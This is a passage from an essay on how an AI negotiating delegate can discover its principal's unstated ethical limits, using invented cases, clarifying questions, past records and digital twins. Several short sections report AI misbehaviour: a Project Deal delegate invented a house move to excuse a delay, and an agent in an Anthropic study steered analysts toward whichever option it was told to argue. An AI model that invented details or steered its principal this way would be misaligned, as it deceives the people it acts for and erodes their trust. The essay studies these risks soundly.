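People do not always give the same verdict when they see an invented case again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs came up in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They went against their own usual choice in at most 1 percent of answers on the three easy pairs, but in 12 to 14 percent on the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

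People took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the reason. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the others. People wavered most between patients to whom they gave nearly equal priority, according to a model that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to each person's answers.

This complicates step 5, which looks for cases that could go either way. In the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, choosing cases by disagreement between models still worked better than choosing at random when answers were noisiest in close cases. The advantage mostly disappeared when the weights varied from one answer to the next.

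People's weights may vary in that way. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 to 83 percent of pairs, depending on the type of model, and models of different people agreed on 73 to 78 percent. Part of the disagreement between sessions arises because sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Even for a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, agreement reached only 89 percent. The comparison also favors the models of different people, which were fitted to answers from every session. Still, one session's answers distinguish a person from others less clearly than one might hope.

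The delegate can repeat the cases that matter, in new words and some days apart. No model can predict Nadia's verdicts more reliably than she repeats them, so there is little point in endlessly refining a case on which she wavers. If she objects on Monday and says "fine" on Thursday, the two answers cancel out, the probability stays at 0.30, and the delegate holds off. It can also note how long she takes to answer, since hesitation may be a sign that she would answer differently another day.

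Asking for reasons also helps when answers are unstable because the case leaves out details. In the kidney interviews, four people wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their judgement. A person who fills such gaps with one assumption today and another next week will seem to contradict herself. If Nadia says she pictured the grower as an old man close to ruin, the delegate should ask again about a healthy firm that has had a bad month.

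### When the principal refuses to name a price

Some people refuse to weigh money against certain things, such as the organs for transplant mentioned earlier. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called such comparisons taboo trade-offs and found that people can be outraged at someone for even considering one. If the delegate raises the amount from 500 euros to 3,000 and then to 10,000, Nadia may feel that it is trying to put a price on her decency.

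The delegate should count a refusal as an objection and stop raising the sum, but it should not conclude that no amount would persuade her. Only 7 percent of the people who read about the shock experiment said they would keep any of the money, yet everyone who actually took part kept some.

A better test replaces the money with something else that matters to Nadia. For example, the florist's agent might press the grower because the shop would otherwise have to lay off two assistants. Tetlock noticed that people are far more willing to weigh one serious moral concern against another than against cash. If Nadia accepts the act in that case, her limit still stands but has an exception.

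### Cases written by a language model

The delegate needs several versions of each case, and a language model can write them quickly. In *D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday dilemmas, a model first lists scenes in which a given value matters and the roles in each scene. It then turns a scene into a dilemma in the first or second person, under instructions that forbid vague phrases such as "you are more inclined to". *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to write forced choices from ten items in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, with cases for each item set at work, in the family and in legal matters. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the largest of these efforts, sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and used language models to write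 requests in which the two values in a pair conflict.

All three studies put the cases to language models, not people. They show that such cases are easy to produce, but not that a person's answers would reveal her limits. Two of them also start from a value and look for a scene that fits it, while Nadia's delegate already has a move in mind and only needs a scene around it.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs* also found that different models kept returning to different topics when writing cases, so a delegate that relies on one model may keep producing the same few kinds. Neutral requests often failed to draw extreme responses from the models being tested, so the researchers added slanted versions. Slanting a case is risky with Nadia, because one sentence about the grower's sick daughter might decide her verdict. But the delegate can use slant openly as a check by telling the same story once from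 the florist's side and once from the grower's. If her verdict differs between the two versions, she probably has no settled view yet.

### Unsaid, tacit and unformed limits

Invented cases are a slow way to find a limit Nadia hasn't mentioned, because she could state the rule if the delegate asked. One case is usually enough to remind her of it.

The method is designed for tacit limits, and the kidney interviews support using it for them, although they did not test it on negotiations. Most participants liked giving each feature a weight but could not supply exact weights. Their reasons for particular decisions revealed more about how they judged than their descriptions of their strategy did. Nadia may likewise know only that the letter to the grower was shabby and that waiting for him to lower his price was not.

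Limits are harder to find when the principal has not yet formed them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. In their experiments with gambles, many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but then put a higher price on the large one. People with a settled preference would have ranked the gambles the same way both times. Nadia might likewise object to pressing the miller to save 6,000 euros, yet say "5,000" if the delegate asked what saving would justify it. Because the delegate has to decide whether to press for a particular saving, it should ask her for a yes or no on that amount instead of asking her to name one.

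People can also form their views as they give reasons for them. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One first said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. This deliberation may bring people closer to the views they would eventually settle on, which is a reason to encourage it.

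But Nadia's view may depend on which cases the delegate happens to show her first. She may conclude that nobody should exploit a supplier's bad luck if the first case shows an agent squeezing an elderly grower, but that doing so is just business if it shows one squeezing a multinational. She may then judge later cases by that principle. The delegate can reduce this effect by opening with a mild case, telling both sides of it and asking again after a week. Without such precautions, two objections would raise the probability to 0.87 even if Nadia had no limit before the first case.

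## Asking clarifying questions before the negotiation

Instead of asking about the florist, the delegate can also ask Nadia about her own miller: "If he turns out to be in difficulty, may I use that to get a lower price?" Her answer is an instruction, so the delegate does not have to generalise from her opinion of somebody else's agent. Answering also takes her only a minute, less than judging a dozen cases would, but she has to know the answer.

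### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the delegate expects the answer to improve the result by enough to outweigh the bother to the principal. A question can meet this test only if at least one possible answer would change what the delegate does.

Suppose again that the probability that Nadia has a limit against pressing the miller is 0.30. Without an answer from her, the delegate holds off and saves nothing. If her answers are always right, then in seven cases out of ten she says she has no limit, and the delegate presses and saves 3,000 euros. In the other three it holds off. Her answer is therefore worth 0.70 × 3,000 = 2,100 euros on average, before accounting for the bother of asking.

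Now let *r* be the probability that her answer is right. Some of her permissions will be mistakes, and if the delegate presses whenever she permits it, the average result is

(1 − *p*) · *r* · *g* − *p* · (1 − *r*) · *L* = 2,100*r* − 6,000(1 − *r*).

At 90 percent reliability, this comes to 1,290 euros. At 70 percent it is −330 euros, so the delegate should hold off no matter what Nadia says, and the question is worth nothing. The break-even reliability is about 74 percent, the same as for a single verdict on an invented case.

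| Reliability of Nadia's answer | Worth of the question if *p* = 0.10, in euros | Worth of the question if *p* = 0.30, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 90 percent | 1,530 | 1,290 |
| 80 percent | 1,060 | 480 |
| 70 percent | 590 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.10 the delegate would press without asking and gain 700 euros on average, so the answer is useful because it may stop the delegate. Even an unreliable objection can do that. At *p* = 0.30 the answer is useful only if it permits the delegate to press, and an unreliable yes is not enough to justify that. This is the main weakness of clarifying questions, because people who have never put their limits into words probably answer less reliably, and a delegate that already suspects a limit may gain nothing by asking them.

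At *p* = 0.30, mistaken permission also costs more than mistaken refusal. Each percentage-point increase in mistaken permission among people who have the limit costs 60 euros on average, while each percentage-point increase in mistaken refusal among people who do not have it costs 21. Since people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, "Should I leave his troubles out of it?" is safer than "May I mention his troubles?"

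A question this valuable is easily worth the bother. If Nadia values her time at 60 euros an hour, two minutes cost her 2 euros. But Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, point out that users trade the quality of decisions against the effort they save, and asking many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating. When the stakes are small, even one question can be too many. In Project Deal, where the median price was 12 dollars, answering a separate question about each item could easily have taken time worth more than the money it saved.

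### The calculation in automated negotiation

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, brought this calculation into their field, building on earlier work in decision theory. Their agent has a probability distribution over how much its user would value each possible agreement, and an estimate of the chance that the other side would accept each one. From these it plans a sequence of offers up to a deadline. For every question it could ask, it works out the best plan after each possible answer:

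value of a question = Σ *P*(answer) · *U*(best plan after that answer) − *U*(best plan now),

where *U* is the plan's expected utility. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, or none if no question is worth its cost.

In their example, an agent trades energy with a neighbour for a user called Alice. It can offer some battery capacity now, which has a known utility *uₓ* of less than 0.75, or some energy 15 minutes later, whose utility could be anything from 0.5 to 1. The later deal averages 0.75, so the agent would offer it first. It could ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 to her. A "yes" changes nothing. A "no" lowers the average to 0.625, and the agent should then lead with the battery if *uₓ* is higher than that. The order matters only if the neighbour would accept either offer. If the chances of acceptance are *αₓ* and *αᵧ*, the question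 is worth

½ · *αₓ* · *αᵧ* · (*uₓ* − 0.625).

With *uₓ* at 0.70 and both chances at 0.8, the question is worth 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. If *uₓ* is below 0.625, the question is worthless, however uncertain the agent is about Alice's preferences. Baarslag and Kaisers therefore reject the common practice of asking whatever reduces uncertainty most. Only a few agreements are likely in any negotiation, and information about the rest is wasted.

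The model needs two changes to fit Nadia's case. It assigns utility only to agreements, so Alice loses only a round when the neighbour refuses an offer. But if the delegate presses the miller and he doesn't give way, it has still breached Nadia's limit and has saved her nothing.

The model also calculates the value of only the next question, because doing so for every possible series of questions is generally intractable. At *p* = 0.30, one answer of 70 percent reliability is worth nothing, so a delegate following the model would never ask for it. But if the delegate asks two such questions and presses only when both answers permit it, the average gain is 489 euros. This assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent, which would require two really different questions, probably asked on different days.

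Later researchers have applied the idea to language models. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that shop and book travel for users, mentions work by Suri and colleagues (2025) that uses the expected value of perfect information to decide whether an agent should ask. That measure assumes the answer is fully reliable. In Nadia's case it would be 2,100 euros even if she had no idea what her limits were, so an agent using it would ask her even when it could not safely act on her answer.

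Telling a model to consider its uncertainty does not replace the calculation. *ACCORD* tested five models, the newest from late 2025, with and without an instruction to state before each step whether they needed to raise something with the user. The instruction did not consistently improve performance. With it, the weakest model, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5 percent of travel bookings, down from 95.7 percent.

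### Two trials among Anthropic's employees

The interviews in Project Deal covered goods, prices and negotiating style, and one question invited tips on using the marketplace. Anthropic turned the answers into each delegate's standing instructions.

The participant who wanted to seem nice and not like a haggler also said he wanted to help colleagues take up hobbies and make things. The interview's question about style partly prompted this, but he brought up his coworkers himself. Another participant told his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third wanted his delegate to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

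Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and found that aggressive instructions brought no significant advantage. Their estimated effect on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points. Aggressive sellers asked for about 26 dollars more per item and got about 6 dollars more, while aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more. Anthropic does not report whether aggressive instructions changed what colleagues thought of one another, which is what the man who wanted to seem nice cared about.

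Two mistakes show gaps in the interviews. One delegate bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Another, negotiating a free day with an employee's dog, blamed a delay on a move to a new home, one of several details that Anthropic calls confabulated. Some principals would object to a delegate inventing details about their private lives, but few would think to forbid it in advance, especially when the lie brings no advantage in the negotiation.

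Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September and was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they like to read. Their delegates then negotiated trades on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well each delegate represented its person. The delegates put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right.

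Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The delegates also traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the delegates lacked information about the participants. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Both trials elicited tastes and style, and neither tested ethical limits. If a delegate guessed Nadia's limits from a general chat only as well as these delegates guessed tastes in books, it would fall well short of the 74 percent it needs. That is a reason to ask her about particular moves rather than rely on a conversation about flour to reveal her limits.

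### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and examples

In 2023 Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews a person about what they want. They tried open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented borderline cases, on subjects including when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The answers were often more informative than instructions people had written on their own, and participants said the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated.

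An open question, such as "Is there anything you would not want me to do to get this price?", can reveal a limit that is missing from the delegate's list. Nadia might mention her promise that the matter of the mouldy flour was closed. She can also give reasons, which can apply to more than one move. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues found that a language model given only product descriptions and a user's past reviews predicted choices on Amazon and Goodreads about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. Cruz and colleagues suggest that a review describes characteristics many products share, whereas an interaction records a single choice.

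But reviewers write about things they have already tried, while Nadia would have to think of acts that nobody has proposed. When Curhan and colleagues asked people to list what mattered in a negotiation, each filled in only four or five lines. The delegate should therefore start with an open question, so that its own list doesn't narrow her thinking, and then ask about the listed moves one by one.

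A yes-or-no question about a listed move is quick, but the answer does not show how strictly Nadia means it. The delegate should not try to judge this from her tone. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested whether small language models could tell from a conversation which of a simulated car buyer's requirements to drop when no car met them all. The best method chose correctly in 56 percent of cases. There were only two or four requirements to choose from, so a guess would have been right half or a quarter of the time. Larger models may do better, but the delegate can ask Nadia in one more question whether she would ever make an exception.

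The delegate can also ask Nadia to recall an episode instead of working out her general rules. For example, it could ask "Have you ever got a good price from a supplier and regretted how you got it?" rather than "What are your rules with suppliers?" The kidney interviews support asking about particular decisions over general accounts, but they did not compare the two kinds of question as ways of finding limits, so the advantage of asking about episodes is inferred. People also tend to remember dramatic events, and Nadia may have no story about a supplier who had to accept her terms. If she does tell one, the delegate should read back the rule it has drawn from it: "So I should never bring up a fault that you have already forgiven?"

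### Helping the principal to form an answer

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that a user often cannot know what she wants until the agent has taught her something. Agents ask most clarifying questions as if she already knew. The paper borrows a distinction between three kinds of feature from the economics of information. People can state what they want in a "search" feature, such as a price, as soon as somebody asks. They recognise what they want in an "experience" feature only when they see real options. They need an explanation before they can know what they want in a "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics.

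The three candidates left on Nadia's list fit this distinction rather well:

| Candidate | What Nadia probably needs | What the delegate does |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a rival offer | Nothing | Asks whether it may |
| Press the miller on his lost customer | A concrete example | Shows her the sentence it would write |
| Pay after 90 days | Knowledge of the consequences | Explains that the smaller bakers may have to pay on delivery, then asks |

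Saracay and colleagues tried the approach on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. In each of ten rounds, a participant saw a question about one feature, such as the neckline, and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature, although 28 percent had described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. Participants stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after asking for examples and in 75 percent after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. The delegate therefore cannot decide in advance how to ask each question. Another baker might understand payment terms well but need to see a draft before she could judge a fake offer.

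These percentages count any written preference as a success. They do not show whether people would have given the same answer a week later or been happy with the sweater. A person who has just read an explanation may also feel obliged to have an opinion.

Agents do badly when users don't yet know what they want. Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark in which simulated users shop for clothes, films or books and discover their preferences only if the agent takes the right step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had every preference from the start, but 27.6 percent after five turns of conversation. In conversation, no model exceeded 56 percent in any domain. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, which would make sense only if users knew all the answers.

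### Preferences people hold and preferences they have yet to form

*ACCORD* also uses simulated users. It distinguishes preferences that users hold but do not mention from "triggered" ones, which they form only when the agent shows them something relevant. With ordinary prompting, the five models scored between 0.66 and 0.88 on the unmentioned preferences, where 1 means satisfying all of them. On triggered preferences, they scored between 0.09 and 0.23 in shopping and between 0.38 and 0.66 in travel. The travel scores may be higher partly because agents chose from only about 14 options per booking, so they could satisfy a preference without knowing about it.

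The high scores on unmentioned preferences do not show that agents are good at asking. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.71 even though it sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed. It must have satisfied many of these preferences by picking sensible products, which works only for preferences that most people share.

The low scores partly reflect the rules of the simulation. A simulated user deflects general questions and reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the specific feature. Real people are less rigid, but Nadia may recognise a limit only when the delegate names the act. A delegate that brings a list of specific acts has a better chance of finding her limits than the agents in the benchmark, which had to come across the relevant feature on their own.

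### Answers that the delegate puts in the principal's mouth

An agent that helps people form preferences can also shape those preferences to suit itself. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a news report in Russian, describes an Anthropic experiment with 50 specialists in causal data analysis. They used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. Each specialist made four choices between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A secret coin toss determined which option the agent argued for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone.

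The analysts sided with the agent in 86 percent of the choices, compared with about 50 percent expected without its influence. Those who had already stated the opposite view changed it 60 percent of the time. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and deferring to a capable assistant on a technical point is reasonable. Nadia knows her own scruples better than the delegate does, but the delegate's job is to cut her costs, and it could easily describe 90-day payment as routine cash management without mentioning the bakers down the road.

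The delegate should ask for its principal's first reaction before explaining anything, then describe the consequences for everyone affected without recommending an answer. It should record both her first reaction and her final one. If she objected at first but changed her mind after the explanation, she may have learnt something or given in, so the delegate should ask her again another day before relying on her permission.

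### Mistaken reasons, good impressions and fatigue

A more general objection is that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and offer a plausible explanation instead, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, when the analysts who worked with Claude Code explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned where those arguments came from.

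The objection applies more to explanations than to verdicts. Nadia can be right that she would hate the letter to the miller but wrong about why. If she says "he's an old friend" when what bothered her was profiting from bad luck, the delegate may conclude that it can press the salt supplier, whom she barely knows. It should treat her reason as a guess and test it by asking her directly about the salt supplier.

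People also adjust their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Nadia may claim more scruples than she has, or fewer if she thinks that a businesswoman ought to be tough. Claiming too few is the more dangerous error, because it gives the delegate permission she will regret. Neutral wording helps with both errors: "Some owners would want me to use this and others would not. Which do you prefer?" The delegate can also tell her that it expects to save 3,000 euros if it presses and nothing extra if it does not, so that she sees how much money she would give up by claiming a scruple only for show.

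Fatigue does more harm by making Nadia's answers careless than by taking up her time. At *p* = 0.30, each percentage point of reliability is worth 81 euros, so if a long questionnaire lowers the reliability of her answer from 90 to 85 percent, the question is worth 405 euros less. Saracay and colleagues allowed their agents at most 20 clarifying questions, based on earlier estimates of how many questions people will tolerate before they give up. Nadia's delegate can ask far fewer. It should start with the most valuable question and stop when the next one is worth less than the attention it takes from her.

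### Letting the principal say that she does not know

The sweater study suggests that the delegate could easily improve its questions by letting Nadia answer "I'm not sure, show me what you mean" as well as yes or no.

Suppose that half of all principals know their limits on a given move and answer with 95 percent reliability, while the other half do not know and are right only half the time. If all of them have to say yes or no, the average reliability is 72.5 percent, and at *p* = 0.30 the question is worth nothing. If those who do not know can say so, and do, the delegate can hold off for them and act on the answers of the rest. The question is then worth 1,695 euros for each principal who knows, or about 850 on average. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer also gives the delegate a clue to the reason for Nadia's silence. These figures are again illustrative, and in practice some people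 will answer confidently without knowing.

If the principal knows her limit but hasn't stated it, asking her is the quickest and most reliable way to find it. The AI negotiator has to ask about a specific move, because she may leave the limit out of her answer to an open question for the same reason she left it out of her instructions.

If a principal has never put a limit into words, she may answer a question about the rule vaguely, or say yes confidently and then change her mind when she sees the letter. The delegate should show her the sentence it would send to the miller and ask whether she would sign it. This is much like asking her to judge a hypothetical case, except that the case is her own and her answer decides whether the sentence is sent.

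If Nadia has not yet formed a limit, calling her answer reliable has no clear meaning, because there is nothing yet for it to match. The delegate should instead aim for an answer she will stand by after the talks. It can make this more likely by explaining the consequences fairly and giving her a few days, though it cannot rule out that she would have decided differently if it had put the matter another way. Her answer still has one advantage over anything the delegate could infer about her. If she knows what pressing the miller involves and permits it, she has made the decision herself, whereas the 1,000 bakers in the earlier example never agreed to the bet that the delegate made for them. If she still cannot decide, the delegate should hold off on pressing the miller and check back with her if the talks come to depend on it.

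## Reading limits from the principal's past dealings

The delegate can also learn about Nadia from her past purchases, without taking up her time. In nine years she has bought flour, salt, boxes and two ovens, and some of her suppliers were in difficulty when they discussed prices with her. If she could have used that to push for a lower price and did not, she may have a limit against doing so. Courts similarly look at the parties' past dealings when a contract leaves a point open, although the written terms take priority.

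Restraint is hard to detect because Nadia's files don't record the moves she never made. To recognize it, the delegate has to know that a move was open to her and would have benefited her.

### How a missing move reveals a limit

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that works out what people are after from how they behave. Most of it infers goals. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the goal as known and inferred the constraints. Their model assumes that people usually choose courses of action with a high reward, but not always. If *R(a)* is the reward from course *a*, then

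*P(a)* = exp(*R(a)*) / *Z* if *a* is allowed, and *P(a)* = 0 if it is forbidden,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all the allowed courses. An extra unit of reward makes a course about 2.7 times as likely.

When a limit rules out a course, its term drops out of *Z*, and every course that remains becomes more likely. A record of *n* independent choices that all respect the limit becomes more likely by a factor of

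(*Z* without the limit / *Z* with the limit)ⁿ.

Tempting courses of action contribute most to *Z*, so the limit that best explains a record is the one that rules out the most attractive moves the person never made. The method can therefore miss a limit on moves that few people would make anyway. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, travellers crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone would have gone that way without the ban.

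Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It located the obstacle from their paths, though it wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. To get a baseline, Scobee and Sastry had recorded them crossing the same space without the obstacle. The main difficulty in applying the method to Nadia is that nobody can observe how she bargains without her scruples.

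The method can also forbid far too much. If it can choose any set of constraints, the most likely set bans everything the person has not done. Nadia has never paid a supplier in advance or ordered salt on a Sunday, but she has no objection to either. One remedy is to choose only from a library of plausible constraints, which for Nadia would be the list of candidates. Scobee and Sastry instead added constraints one at a time and stopped when the next one hardly improved the fit. When they used fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, many of the constraints they found were false.

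*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the method. It starts from the same likelihood but trains a neural network to recognise forbidden actions, so it can handle quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or price. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers extensions to settings where outcomes depend partly on chance and where several agents act at once. Both extensions would help in a negotiation, because the miller makes choices too. But in the basic case the method still assumes that the reward is known and that the record contains no violations, and Nadia's delegate can't count on either assumption.

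### Six chances that Nadia passed up

Suppose the files contain six occasions when a supplier other than the miller was in trouble and Nadia let the price stand. The delegate starts with a probability of 0.30 that she has the limit, based on what people in her position usually object to. If she has it, she would hold off all six times. Otherwise, the chance that she would do so depends on how often people without the limit press for a better price when they can.

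If they press 40 percent of the time, that chance is 0.60⁶ = 0.047, and

*p* = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.047) = 0.90.

If they press only 5 percent of the time, it is 0.95⁶ = 0.74, and

*p* = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.74) = 0.37.

Nadia did exactly the same thing in both calculations. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about other people.

| How often people without the limit press | Probability of a limit, starting from 0.30 | Starting from 0.05 |
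|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 20 percent | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 5 percent | 0.37 | 0.07 |

A delegate that starts from 0.30 would hold off anyway, since 0.30 is already above the threshold of 0.13 and restraint can only raise the probability. The six occasions matter more to a delegate that starts from 0.05, which would have pressed without them but holds off in the first two rows.

They also affect whether the delegate should ask Nadia a question. At 0.37, a question she answers correctly 90 percent of the time is worth about 960 euros. At 0.90, the same question is worth nothing, because the delegate could act on her permission only if her answers were right more than 98 percent of the time.

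In Scobee and Sastry's formula, people who have only two courses of action and gain from pressing would press more than half the time. A rate of 40 percent therefore implies that something besides money counts against pressing, such as the awkwardness of the conversation. The delegate could estimate the rate from how often other bakers press, but some of them have the limit themselves. If 28 percent of all bakers press and 30 percent have the limit, the rate among the rest is 0.28 / 0.70, or 40 percent. The delegate already used the 30 percent figure as its starting point, so an error in it enters the calculation twice.

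### Other reasons for holding back

Nadia may have held back for reasons unrelated to a limit. Her files can help distinguish four of these reasons.

| Why she may have held back | What the delegate can check | What it does with the six occasions |
|---|---|---|
| No opportunity | Whether the price was open to discussion at the time | Drops those on which it was fixed |
| No knowledge | Whether she had heard of the supplier's trouble before she signed | Drops those on which she had not |
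| No nerve | Whether she bargained hard with suppliers who were doing well | Counts all six as little more than one, if she never did |
| Fear of retaliation | Whether she also spared suppliers she would never need again | Gives those the most weight |

An occasion doesn't count toward the record if the principal had no chance to press or didn't know of one. If only two of the six occasions were real chances, the probability at a 40 percent rate of pressing is 0.54 instead of 0.90.

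Lack of nerve weakens the inference more, because it affects every occasion in the same way. The calculation above treats each refusal as an independent decision. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the people without the limit always press and the other 60 percent never do, because they dread the conversation. The average rate is still 40 percent, but the chance that someone without the limit refuses six times is now 0.60. The probability of a limit then rises only to 0.42, and a seventh refusal would not change it. One tough letter from Nadia to a prosperous oven manufacturer would be more useful, since it would show that she can press when she wants to.

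A lack of nerve is also the explanation that the delegate should be most careful not to mistake for a limit. A person who hates haggling has a good reason to leave it to a machine, and she may be delighted when it gets a discount she never dared to ask for. But people often feel a tacit limit as discomfort too, and Nadia herself may not know whether she was timid or ashamed. The delegate can tell the two apart only by using an invented case or a question, such as how she would feel if somebody else had made the call.

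If Nadia went easy on the salt supplier because he might have charged her more the following year, that expected cost is part of the value of the deal, *v(a)*, rather than a limit, and a large enough saving would outweigh it. The best evidence of a limit comes from suppliers who could not retaliate, such as a shopfitter who was closing down.

The files may also misrepresent how Nadia bargains. She may have pressed people by telephone, in which case her emails make her look gentler than she is. Or somebody else may have done the bargaining. If her bookkeeper dealt with the salt supplier for five years, the restraint in those letters may have been his.

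### Conduct that the principal regrets

Now suppose that in the third year Nadia did press a small firm that made her boxes. It was close to bankruptcy, and she used this to get 900 euros off. She has been ashamed of it ever since.

Scobee and Sastry's model gives a limit a probability of zero if the record contains a single breach of it. They acknowledge that this is too strict and suggest relaxing it in future work. For Nadia it would be a serious mistake, because the delegate would treat the one deal she most regrets as grounds for pressing the miller.

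A simple repair is to assume that people with the limit occasionally break it. Suppose they press at one opportunity in ten. A record of one breach and six refusals then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.90⁶ = 0.053 if Nadia has the limit and 0.40 × 0.60⁶ = 0.019 if she does not. This raises the probability that she has it from 0.30 to 0.55. These rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If people with the limit pressed at only one opportunity in a hundred, the breach would outweigh the six refusals, and the probability would fall from 0.30 to 0.18.

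The breach may also have been an exception. If the bakery was about to close that year, Nadia may have a limit that she sets aside in an emergency. The delegate should therefore look at what was at stake for her at the time and what she did afterwards. Paying the box maker's invoices early for the next year would suggest that she was trying to make up for the breach.

As in the shock experiment, what Nadia once did may not be what she wants done in her name. The delegate can easily check by mentioning the episode and asking whether she would want the same again.

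### Predicting a person from edits, emails and surveys

Six occasions in nine years provide little evidence, but Nadia's mailbox holds thousands of messages. A language model can read them all, along with her edits to earlier drafts and anything it remembers from previous conversations, and guess what she would say about the miller.

Edits are the most promising evidence. Suppose the delegate drafts a letter saying that the salt supplier's warehouse is half empty, and Nadia deletes that sentence. Her deletion rules out two of the four rival explanations, that the move was unavailable and that she didn't know about it, although she may have cut the sentence only because the letter was too long. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) presents an early method of this kind, in which a model describes the preference that seems to lie behind a user's edits and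 uses the description when it writes the next draft. The method beat its baselines on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 played the user in both, and a simulated user with a fixed preference edits more consistently than a tired person does.

Researchers have tested predictions about real people mostly with survey answers. In this work, a digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and answers new questions as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public data set for building such twins. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions in four rounds, which took 2.42 hours on average. The questions covered personality, economic attitudes, thinking skills and other topics.

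Twins built from these answers predicted held-back answers with an average accuracy of 72 percent, according to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). People's own earlier answers matched their later ones only about 82 percent of the time, which is roughly the highest accuracy a twin can reach. The twins achieved 88 percent of that.

But a score of 72 percent may still reflect little knowledge of individuals. If seven people in ten give the same answer to a question, a program with no information about Nadia scores 70 percent by always predicting that answer. The delegate needs to know how much her files add to that baseline. In the books trial at Anthropic, the gain over guessing was only about 11 percentage points. The problem is worse for unusual scruples, because a twin that always predicted the common answer could score well on average and miss every limit peculiar to one person.

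*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* then reports a harder test, in which the same people and their twins took part in new studies with material that neither had seen. The twins largely failed to mimic their humans, though results varied by topic and by person. This result is more relevant to Nadia, whose files contain nothing about a miller who has lost his largest customer.

All these people had answered questions written for the purpose, whereas Nadia has only ordinary business records. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published work lacked twins built from existing records, such as customer databases and loyalty schemes, and uses existing panel data. It counts a twin as successful if its behaviour could have been observed in a similar person. That standard is sensible for market research, where errors about individuals can cancel out, but it is too low for a delegate, because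 a person very similar to Nadia may have no objection to pressing the miller.

A model of people in general might estimate how often people without the limit press, which is the figure missing from the calculation above. *Synthetic Personalities* mentions a language model of this kind, which researchers fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. But that model learned from laboratory tasks, and so far this use is only a suggestion.

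### Whether conduct carries over to a delegate

Nadia's files show only what she did herself, and people do not always want a machine to behave as they would. Experiments have found differences in both directions.

The largest differences come from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, according to the number reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

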